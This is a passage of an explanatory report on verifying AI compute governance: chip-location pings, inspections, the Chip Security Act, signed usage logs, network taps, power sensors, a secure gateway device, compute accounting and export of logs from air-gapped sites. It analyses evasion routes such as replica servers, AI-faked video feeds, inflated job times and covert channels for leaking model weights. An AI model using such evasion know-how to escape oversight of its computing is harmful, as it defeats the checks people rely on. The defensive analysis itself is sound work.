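Ten uncertain inputs with five possible values each give 9.8 million combinations, so a large number of scenarios does little by itself to strengthen the result. The strength of the result depends on whether the researchers chose realistic ranges for costs and detection rates.

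Published cost estimates favor pings. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The annual range matches an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. These costs grow slowly with the number of chips because one landmark can ping every chip in its region. By contrast, an inspectorate has to pay for each site it visits.

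A simple model, separate from CSET's, shows when visits would cost less per detection than pings. Suppose the landmark network costs F a year and catches a share p of the diverted chips. The approved chips belong at S sites, a visit to one site costs c, and inspectors who visited every site once a year would catch a share q. With D diverted chips, each detection costs F/(pD) with pings and cS/(qD) with visits. D divides both costs, so the amount of smuggling doesn't affect which method is cheaper.

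If pings and visits catch the same share, visits are cheaper only when a full round of them costs less than the network. At an assumed $20,000 per visit, a round costs less than the most expensive network if there are fewer than 625 sites, and less than the cheapest if there are fewer than 125. If pings caught only half the share that visits did, both limits would double.

CSET's result would follow from this model if its scenarios always had enough sites, or expensive enough visits, to stay above these limits. This assumption seems reasonable for export controls, which cover chips scattered among many foreign buyers, but it may not hold for a treaty on very large training runs. If such a treaty covered 50 sites, visiting each one once would cost $1 million in total, less than the cheapest network in the IAPS estimate, although a network for 50 sites would also need fewer landmarks.

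The model also leaves out the work that follows an alarm. A missed ping may only mean that a chip has broken. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, staff replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs each year, according to research that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, 4,500 of every million exported chips would stop responding each year because they had broken, and a smuggler could try to pass off diverted chips as broken ones. BIS could ask owners to produce the broken chips, but someone would have to examine them.

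### How remote alarms could trigger visits

Avellar and Grunewald rated similar methods on their own scale. A "high" rating for effectiveness means a method is hard to evade even for a well-resourced buyer linked to a state. The ratings are their judgments, not test results. The last column gives CSET's verdict on the closest method in its study.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Meets CSET's criteria |
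|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Not invasive | No direct equivalent |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Pings | High | Not invasive | Yes |

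The clearest disagreement is over whether to ask owners to return chips. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who still had access to a chip might get it back in time. They would require an established courier to make this harder. They also warn that an owner could send a replica or put the right serial number on the wrong chip, a risk that supports CSET's doubts about security.

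A newer weakness of video is that an operator could use AI to generate a convincing feed of a compliant data center. An auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Since every method can be evaded, Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering several. Pings would run continuously as the first check, video sessions would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit only when an anomaly appeared or an export was high-risk.

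Using remote pings to choose which sites to inspect greatly reduces the number of visits. At the assumed $20,000 per visit, inspecting 1,000 sites annually would cost $20 million. If pings raised unexplained alarms at 30 of those sites, visiting only those 30 would cost $600,000.

The saving comes with a risk, since an operator who fakes the pings may never see an inspector. If BIS also inspected a few sites at random, including some with perfect records, that operator could still be caught. The inspections would also show how often the pings were wrong, which BIS could not learn from the pings alone.

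Nvidia appears to be setting up a private arrangement of this kind. It will require foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring software and will send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### The replica servers

A 2026 US indictment describes how inspectors can be misled during a visit. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the real servers had already gone to China, and the scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace them during an inspection. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while the inspectors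 were there.

If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted boxes and read labels would have reported no problems. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list supplied in advance, and to check that the equipment works. They suggest attestation by a chip that is switched on for stronger confirmation.

The inspector could authenticate the chip much as a landmark server does, by sending it a fresh random number and checking its signature against the vendor's records. An empty replica could not produce a valid signature, but one with a network connection might pass the number to the real chip in China and return that chip's signature. The inspector therefore has to disconnect the server from every network first or time the reply, which would amount to a ping over a few meters.

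Testing a random sample keeps the work manageable. If 5% of a site's chips are missing or fake, an inspector who asks to test 45 chips, picked at random by serial number from the export records, has a 90% chance of finding at least one problem (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). The inspector has to choose from the records because a sample of the chips shown on site would miss any that had been removed.

A stolen key could defeat both this test and a remote ping, but an inspector on site can open the server and examine the chip. Inspectors can also test chips that are still in their boxes by plugging a sample into a test server, which covers the period before installation, when pings don't work.

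### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for smuggling, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The original bill gave the department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, while the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 allows a year.

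The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it need not be part of the chip, despite its name. The committee text quoted by Rehman lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one option. Because the department would choose among the options, it could accommodate data centers that have no outside connection and so could not respond to pings.

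It also means the Act could turn out strong or weak. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator might have time before an announced audit to move incriminating equipment or bring in replicas. CSET would accept only methods that meet its four criteria, and it judges that inventory tools don't. If the department accepted inventories compiled by the owners, companies could comply without giving BIS much reliable information.

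Chip companies have opposed the bill mainly on grounds of cost and feasibility. In July 2025 industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), asked the House committee to reconsider its "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a technical review first, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

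Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that company representatives had privately said they could do what the bill would require. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

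Foster's account is one supporter's memory of private conversations, but it fits Nvidia's later decision to require foreign neoclouds to run location software. Nvidia evidently thinks the software works. The SIA's objection is still partly valid for chips in storage, owners who resist, and vendors without a similar service.

By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Supporters had been trying since July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to it, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century,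 so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. R Street Institute (2026), in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, complains that this route limits debate on the proposal.

On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, Faisal reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text was due within days. As of December 5, 2026, the Act was close to passage but not yet law. If it passes that month, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a license to operate advanced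 GPUs.

### Why usage logs are a different problem

A ping shows where a chip is now, even if earlier pings are missing. Suppose a data center's connection fails for all of May. If its chips respond from the registered site on June 1, the verifier knows they are there. The chips could have gone abroad and come back, but moving thousands of them twice in a month would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

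A verifier can tolerate missed pings much more easily than missing log entries. If a usage log has no entries for May, good records for June can't show what the chips did in May. In that month, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could exceed the treaty's limit without moving.

This difference makes visits more valuable for collecting usage logs than for checking location. An inspector who checks serial numbers learns where the chips are only on the day of the visit, while pings can report their location every day. Stored logs, however, can show the inspector what the chips did on every day since the last visit. CSET's cost ranking therefore doesn't carry over to usage logs, and visits could well be more cost-effective for a verifier who only needs to prove a violation afterward.

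The speed of light limits how much an operator can falsify a ping's timing. No physical law prevents a chip from underreporting its operations, so a usage log depends more heavily on trusted firmware or independent evidence.

The replica case applies to log collection because an operator could show an inspector a decoy server with a complete, correctly signed log of harmless work while the chips that did the forbidden work ran elsewhere. Before copying a log, the inspector should have the chip in the rack sign a newly generated number and confirm that the same chip signed the log entries.

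A gap in uploaded records can trigger a visit, just as a missed ping can. The inspector would then look for the missing entries, so the site would have to keep its own copy of the records for at least as long as it takes to arrange a visit.

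## Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most recent designs for checking AI agreements use a form of store-and-forward, in which a small piece of evidence leaves the data center early and the full record stays inside. They differ in what they record and in how much each side has to trust the other's equipment.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks, including network taps and power sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a Secure Gateway Device, which hashes everything that enters or leaves a cluster. In November 2026, Lifland, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made related proposals for AI companies to log every job and publish how they divided their computing, with auditors checking the totals. Another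 design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a security processor next to each AI chip.

| Design | What it records | What stays in the building | What leaves, and how often | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Samples of the data chips exchange | The sampled data | Hashes or the result of a check, on no fixed schedule | A trusted cluster reads the data, and the verifier sees the result |
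| Power sensors | Current or power drawn | Code, data and model weights | Readings or alarms, continuously | The verifier |
| Secure Gateway Device | All traffic in and out of the cluster | The full traffic | Hashes, continuously | The verifier gets the hashes, and a secure facility reads chosen records |
| Workload disclosures | Every job, with its user and GPU-hours | The company's database | Shares of total computing, perhaps every two weeks | Auditors read the database, and the public reads the shares |
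| Security processor beside the chip | Each job and its operation count | Code, data and model weights | Signed receipts, as often as the rule requires | The verifier |

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues based their plan on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Its six layers are:

- Security features in AI chips, such as firmware that logs the chip's activity
- Network taps that copy the data passing between chips
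- Sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- Programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- Interviews with staff
- Intelligence gathering by governments

Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so an operator would have to defeat all six. The last three need little new technology and could start soonest. They can also catch things a log would miss, since a technician who helped disconnect a sensor knows about it even if the remaining records look normal. But they work only if somebody who knows about the violation reveals it, deliberately or by accident, and a small, loyal group might keep it secret.

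A tap between chips gives the most direct evidence of training, because it copies the results the chips exchange at each step. It can keep only a sample of this traffic. If it recorded one millisecond at random moments, about once every 1,000 seconds, it would store a millionth of the traffic, or between 9 and 860 gigabytes a day at the rates Baker and colleagues calculate. Sampling suits rules about large runs, because the 58-day run in the earlier example would appear in about 5,000 samples, while a ten-minute job would have a 45% chance of appearing in at least one.

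The verifier still has to work out what a sample shows, and could do so by re-running the declared training step on a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's design. The more general problem is confirming from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as one of the remaining research challenges.

Power sensors produce much less data and reveal much less. Kimpson's coil, for example, gives the verifier a record of the current but no information about the model's weights. In a day-long test, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted inference, typically three seconds after each began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

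One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but it suggests that false alarms would be a problem at larger scale. If 100,000 GPUs each had a monitor that raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 270,000 a day. It would have to look for alarms raised by many chips at once, which a large training run should cause but random errors should not. Kimpson tested only one GPU running a small model of 168 million weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a cluster.

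Before remote monitoring starts, someone has to visit the site to record permitted work, and the operator can sabotage that recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second windows of permitted work, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The added windows caused no extra alarms, and a test with undisguised training didn't reveal the problem because the monitor still caught it.

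A verifier can instead record labeled examples on its own chips and use them to teach a program to recognize training. According to Kimpson, a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp built this way was 97% accurate on families of models not in its examples, but its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% against one disguise that was also missing from them. A further test for each update of the model's weights raised detection to at least 98%. This approach avoids relying on the operator's recording, but the verifier has to anticipate how the operator might disguise its work.

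### How compute accounting works

Logs, taps and sensors can all feed into compute accounting, in which the verifier subtracts the work it has checked from the total the chips could have done. Suppose a site has ten identical chips and the verifier checks one day:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total capacity (10 chips for 24 hours) | 240 |
| Declared training that passed the checks | 150 |
| Declared inference that passed the checks | 60 |
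| Idle time confirmed by power readings | 20 |
| Unexplained | 10 |

Suppose the operator has lost six chip-hours of inference records. The verifier can then subtract only 54 chip-hours of inference, so the unexplained total rises from 10 to 16 chip-hours. A missing log counts against the operator whether the operator deleted it or a disk failed. An operator can't hide a forbidden job by erasing its records, because the chips' capacity stays in the total.

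Honest operators lose records too, so the rule needs to allow some unexplained chip-hours. If it allowed 5% of capacity, or 12 chip-hours in this example, the site would pass with 10 unexplained chip-hours and fail with 16. An operator could deliberately use this allowance for forbidden work, and on a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously.

The operator can also cheat by overstating how long legitimate work took. If the declared training needed only 120 chip-hours, the operator could report 150 and use the other 30 for a secret job, and the unexplained total would still be 10. Re-running part of the declared training would show that the job was real, but not how long it should have taken. The verifier therefore needs a good estimate of how fast the operator could have done the work. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as another open problem, along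 with predicting how much power a job should draw.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device monitors the connection between a cluster and the outside world to stop an operator from sending out the results of undeclared work. The operator could still train a forbidden model inside the cluster, but would have trouble getting it out.

Internet traffic usually arrives encrypted, so the device sits just behind the gateway server that decrypts it, where it can hash readable data. The hashes go to the verifier over a separate optical fiber. The operator keeps the full traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

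A hash sent early commits the operator to one version of the record. Suppose the cluster sends a customer an answer on March 3, and the verifier receives a hash of the record moments later. On June 1, the verifier picks that hash and asks for the data behind it. The operator gives the data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash to confirm that the data has not changed. The facility then runs the declared model on the customer's request and checks that it produces the recorded answer.

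If the operator had sent out part of a secretly trained model on March 3, it would have no good response in June. Innocent substitute data would have a different hash. The real data would match the hash, but no declared job would produce them. If the operator had deleted the data, it couldn't answer the request.

This arrangement fixes the evidence before anyone needs to read it. The verifier can ask for a record an hour or a year later, so the reporting latency depends mostly on how often it asks and how quickly the facility can check the answers. The verifier can also return to old records after discovering a new way of cheating.

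### How many records the verifier has to check

Random checks can expose widespread cheating in records, as well as missing chips. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of its records, regardless of how much traffic the cluster sent.

A stolen or secretly trained model could be a much smaller share of the traffic. In the design's worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around each token. The cluster would send out 80 gigabytes a second, or 620 petabytes in 90 days. A two-terabyte model mixed into that traffic would make up about three millionths of it. If all records were the same size, 3,200 checks would have only a 1% chance of picking any part of the model. A 90% chance would take about 720,000 checks,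 or 8,000 a day. That might be manageable for machines, but not for inspectors reading each record.

Storing the traffic looks affordable. At 80 gigabytes a second, the operator would fill 230 drives a day, each holding 30 terabytes. If each drive cost $1,000, 90 days of storage would cost about $21 million. That is less than 0.3% of the cost of the cluster's GPUs, which would be $8 billion at an assumed $40,000 per GPU. Most of the stored data would be repetitive formatting, which compresses well.

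### How both sides can trust the gateway

Each side has reason to distrust a device that the other side built. The operator fears that the device will send the verifier more than hashes, and the verifier fears that the operator will change the hashes. The design addresses both problems with optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber so that two recipients get the same signal. The operator gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can compute the hashes for itself. It also controls a stage that resends the hashes on its own timing, so the verifier's equipment can't hide a message in the gaps between them. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this stage didn't alter anything.

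Both sides therefore need to trust only simple optical parts, which they can inspect. This is a large advantage over designs that need a processor both sides trust. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey, cited in the gateway proposal, that no single technique can give enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden changes when the adversary is highly capable.

The device also has to remove places where the operator could hide messages. Every packet of internet traffic has a header with some values the sender can choose freely, such as starting sequence numbers. The device overwrites these with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate one, each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. As long as one side picks randomly, the other can't steer the result.

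The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A re-run may not reproduce every token exactly because hardware arithmetic varies slightly, so the check has to tolerate some deviation. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. At 400 million tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every GPU serves customers at full speed and that the operator controls all the outputs. The leak would shrink toward zero if the model always gave identical answers under identical conditions, as some inference software now ensures.

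Faked hardware failures leak much less. A cluster of this size should have about 96 failures a day, and the operator could choose when each one interrupts an answer. The timing could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is far too slow for leaking a model but enough for a short text message.

The gateway also works only if data has no other way out. An employee could carry a model out on a drive, so someone would have to guard the building, which the design does not cover.

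### Published accounts of computing use

Lifland, Dean and Larsen want companies to show what share of their computing goes to developing more capable AI, starting from the companies' own job records. These reports, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures, are meant to support pacing, or deliberately delaying that development.

A company would keep a database of all the GPU-hours it uses. What it logs for each job depends on the type of work:

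| Type of work | Who started it | What else the company logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, with links to any jobs or AI agents it started and to the agent that launched it |
| Inference for customers | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | The user's key | The same details, plus links to research jobs it launched |
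| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and a link to the work it monitors |

Every entry also includes the GPU type and the time. The company leaves out transcripts when it has promised a customer not to keep them.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI tools and staff sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Jobs that serve both safety and capabilities count toward capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity was idle.

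In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work uses 66% of a company's computing, including 2% for customer inference that later feeds into training. After the company slows down, that share falls to 20%, and the share that only serves customers rises to 51%. The company would publish such figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

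It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of that computing were mislabeled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including a mislabeled project, but if 2% were, the chance would be 45%. A reader would still have to recognize the mislabeling from a short description.

Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible computing matches the disclosure and making sure the company has no hidden computing. To check the visible computing, the auditor can compare the database with the code and transcripts. Ruling out hidden computing requires an inventory of the company's chips and something like compute accounting. The company could also rent chips elsewhere, so the auditor can't limit the search to buildings the company owns.

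The database is easier to falsify than a log that the chip signs, because the company's own software writes the database. Early commitment could help here too, because if the company sent the auditor a hash of each day's entries, it couldn't reclassify a job months later without detection. But it could still enter false information on the day.

The public figures reveal little about any one job, but competitors would learn from them how a company divides its resources. The auditor would see much more, including code, datasets and many customer transcripts. A company might allow an accounting firm this access under a confidentiality agreement, but a government seems less likely to let a rival state's auditors see the same database.

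### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that added measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure, but nobody has tried the system.

If the error is a share of the company's total computing, it matters more for larger companies. With 100,000 of the chips in the earlier treaty example, 6% equals 6,000 chips, which would need about 193 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a million chips, the hidden 6% would reach the limit in 19 days and could complete the full 5×10²⁶ FLOP run in 96 days. A seemingly small percentage error would therefore let the largest companies seriously violate a limit on single runs.

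The same error matters less for a limit on a company's overall capabilities work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting that work to 15% of computing. A company that appears to be at the limit might actually be using 21%, still far below the 66% in their example. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by a year, but say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan.

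An overall limit would cover the experiments that a limit on training runs leaves out. Denain and Wu found that these experiments take most of the research computing at the companies they studied. Lifland gives another reason to include experiments. If a rule delays only training runs, researchers keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Progress could jump when training resumes, or another country could steal the improvements.

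The classification is the weak point because sensors can distinguish training from inference but cannot detect whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the category has many edge cases and warn that employees could deceive the company's own leaders. They want companies to publish the figures where false reporting carries legal liability, such as in financial statements, so that executives have a reason to check them.

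### Receipts from a processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would require less trust in the operator. In this design, a small security processor sits next to the AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. The processor can observe the data going in and out of the chip and sign a receipt for each job. A receipt might contain a hash of the program, the number of operations and the start and end times. The operator would keep the program and data, and the verifier would compare the receipts with the operator's declaration.

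Baker and colleagues group this design with network taps because it also intercepts data between chips. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's firmware, but both sides would have to trust the security processor, a requirement the gateway avoids. The strongest versions would also need redesigned hardware around the chip, whereas an operator can add a gateway or a power sensor to an existing data center much more easily.

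A processor in this position could also block forbidden jobs. That would stop a violation without waiting for an analyst, but it would bring back China's complaint about remote shutdown. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any device that both checks and enforces rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action.

### Political demand

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. The letter asked the government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. This request creates a demand for verification but doesn't settle what companies should log.

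In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. To check compliance, a verifier would need to know which model each job ran and who used it. A count of operations wouldn't be enough, because a company might break the rule with a modest amount of inference. Dean and Larsen's database would record both the model and the user, and with reports every two weeks, an auditor would have at least four chances to check during a 60-day wait.

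Examining a company's internal jobs might not be enough. Lifland points out that the company could run its own model through its public service and use the results internally, or do its research with another company's model. The auditor would therefore have to examine customer inference too.

### Which parts exist as hardware

Some of the equipment is already in use or under test. Network taps and optical splitters are ordinary commercial products. Kimpson recorded real current from an H200 hosted by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo is also building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with recomputation. The pilot uses a method called DiFR, which checks whether a declared model produced a given output while allowing for small differences in hardware arithmetic.

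The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers on which others try to defeat verification methods. According to Amodo, a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Such tests matter more than demonstrations with a cooperative operator because many methods work well until someone tries to fool them.

The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Its designers note that other researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits a second with commercial switches. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The trusted clusters that would re-run an operator's jobs and the processors that would sign receipts for two rival states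 are still only proposals. The workload disclosures need logging software and auditors who understand AI research, but no new hardware.

The current prototypes are better suited to a ban on training than to a limit such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimpson's monitor treats all training as forbidden, and the gateway's designers focused on traffic from customer inference. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in proving that a data center runs only permitted models and does no training. Proving this is easier than proving that a training run stayed within a limit, but Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into it, because verified training would allow some development to continue.

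None of these systems is ready to support a treaty. A pause on training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer disclaims expertise. Verification tools would then make it possible to turn the data centers back on for permitted work.

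## Getting logs out of air-gapped and classified facilities

The Secure Gateway Device sends out hashes moments after the traffic passes, but some AI computing has no outside network connection. Governments keep computers that hold secrets off the internet so that intruders can't reach them remotely and stolen data can't be sent out quickly. Some power companies and factories isolate their control systems for the same reasons.

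Advanced AI models now run on classified government networks. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to deploy their AI on its secret and top secret networks. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), it was unclear whether all eight had full authorization yet, but the department had already used Anthropic's models in classified work through the software company Palantir.

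More computing is coming to classified facilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, will run its cloud inside secure data centers for US intelligence and defense agencies. The US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, has set up a cloud with Amazon for secret weapons data (NNSA, 2026). According to NNSA, Los Alamos, where scientists have long run classified weapons simulations, expects two supercomputers built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in 2027 and 2028.

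The Pentagon agreements cover deploying AI that companies have already developed, but an isolated site can also train models. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies train Nvidia's open models on their own data without connecting to unsecured networks. Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computing than the 10²⁶ FLOP limit in the earlier treaty example, but a site with enough chips could use them for a much larger training run.

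### What an air gap prevents

A classified network can link many buildings and isn't necessarily air-gapped in the strict sense, so a cleared official in another city could receive usage logs live. An air gap prevents live upload to a regulator or foreign verifier on an ordinary network, but the records can still reach them by other means.

Staff at isolated sites already move files across the air gap by hand. Mohseni (2025) writes in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that moving data between unclassified and classified US defense systems often meant burning CDs. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) has since approved a faster link for some of its software developers.

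For usage logs, the main drawback of an air gap is delay. If a site exports its records once a week and spends three days reviewing them, the oldest record is ten days old when it leaves. If analysis and the official response take another 21 days, as in the earlier example, the verifier could order a 58-day training run to stop on about day 31, just over halfway through. That is ten days later than with an immediate upload, but 20 days earlier than the worst case with monthly visits.

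### One export, step by step

Suppose a treaty requires a classified site with 100,000 chips to hand over hourly records every week. No site does this today. The steps below follow US and Australian guidance on taking data off secret systems and add the chip's own signature.

1. A computer inside the site collects the signed records from the servers, about 16.8 million of them a week.
2. Software keeps only the fields that the treaty lists, such as chip identity, time and number of operations.
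3. A security officer reviews the file, authorizes its release and signs it.
4. Staff write the file to a new disc, which they don't bring back into the site.
5. A courier takes the disc to the verifier, and each person who handles it signs for it.
6. The verifier checks the officer's signature on the file and the chips' signatures on the records, then looks for missing entry numbers.

The review is the hardest step to do well. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, requires in its *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) that a trustworthy source review, authorize and digitally sign all data leaving a secret or top secret system. When staff export data by hand, they must also check signatures, look for classification markings and search the text for keywords. Data that fail any check stay in quarantine until someone reviews them.

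Keyword searches don't help much with a table of numbers, and nobody can read 16.8 million entries, so software has to confirm that every entry has the right format and that each number is physically possible. The officer can then concentrate on whether the agreed fields are safe to release. Numbers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, such as how heavily a weapons laboratory used its machines before a test.

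The file format also matters. The *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), a template from DCSA, the Pentagon's industrial security agency, lists plain text, HTML and three image formats for transfers to a lower classification. Plain text suits a usage log because it has fewer places to hide data than a complex document. The form also states that anything written on a classified system keeps that system's highest classification unless staff carry out an approved transfer procedure. This applies even to a disc that holds only harmless operation counts.

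The Defense Security Service's older *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* gives an idea of what a custody record could contain. It tells contractors to log each document they take off SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. Each entry includes the document's time, subject, type and size, the people involved, and the serial number of the computer that wrote the disc. The Australian Signals Directorate says the full transfer log of a secret system should be verified at least monthly.

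These procedures protect the state's secrets. The chip's signature lets the verifier detect whether a courier has edited the records, so custody records are more useful for finding out what happened to a disc that never arrived.

The verifier may also want to send data into the facility, such as a fresh random number that a chip signs to show that its record count is current. Imports can introduce malware. Investigators believe that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, entered an isolated plant on removable media. A random number is short enough for staff to type in from paper, so it needs no removable media, and the chip's signed response can leave with the next export.

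### Removing a secret field without breaking the signature

A chip normally signs each log entry as a whole, so any change to the entry invalidates the signature. If a security officer deletes the name of a secret program, the verifier can't tell this legitimate redaction from a fraudulent edit.

One solution is for the chip to sign each field separately, so that the officer can leave out the secret ones. Each signature must then cover the chip's identity and the entry number along with the field. Otherwise the operator could put the low operation count from an idle hour next to the times from a busy hour, and every signature would still be valid.

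The chip can also replace secret fields with hashes before it signs the entry, which then needs only one signature:

| Field | Value inside the site | What the chip signs and the site releases |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 0417 | 0417 |
| Entry number | 8,412 | 8,412 |
| Time | 14:00 to 15:00 | 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Operations | 1.44×10¹⁸ | 1.44×10¹⁸ |
| Program | Secret | Hash of the name and a random number |
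| User | Secret | Hash of the name and a random number |

The verifier checks the signature on the last column exactly as it arrives. If there is a dispute a year later, a cleared inspector can ask for the program's name and random number, hash them, and compare the result with the released hash. The operator can't substitute a more innocent-sounding name, because the hashes wouldn't match. Mobile driver's licenses use a similar method to let people prove their age without showing their address.

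The operator can choose the random numbers itself, because they only keep outsiders from guessing the names, and a badly chosen number wouldn't help the operator cheat. Letting the operator choose them also makes it harder for a hidden function in the chip to leak data disguised as random numbers.

An entry takes 160 bytes, with 8 bytes for each open field, 32 for each hash and 64 for the signature. A week of entries from 100,000 chips takes 2.7 gigabytes, or about 3.6 gigabytes encoded as plain text, and fits on an ordinary DVD.

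Adding entries together causes another problem, because the chips never signed the total. Pedersen commitments can solve it. For each entry, the chip signs a commitment C = gᵐhʳ, where m is the number of operations, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public values in a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying all the commitments gives g raised to the sum of the m's, times h raised to the sum of the r's. The operator reveals only those two sums, and the verifier checks that they match the product, so the verifier learns the total but none of the individual counts.

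All of these methods have to be part of the firmware, since the operator can't restructure an entry after the chip has signed it.

### Sending records through a data diode

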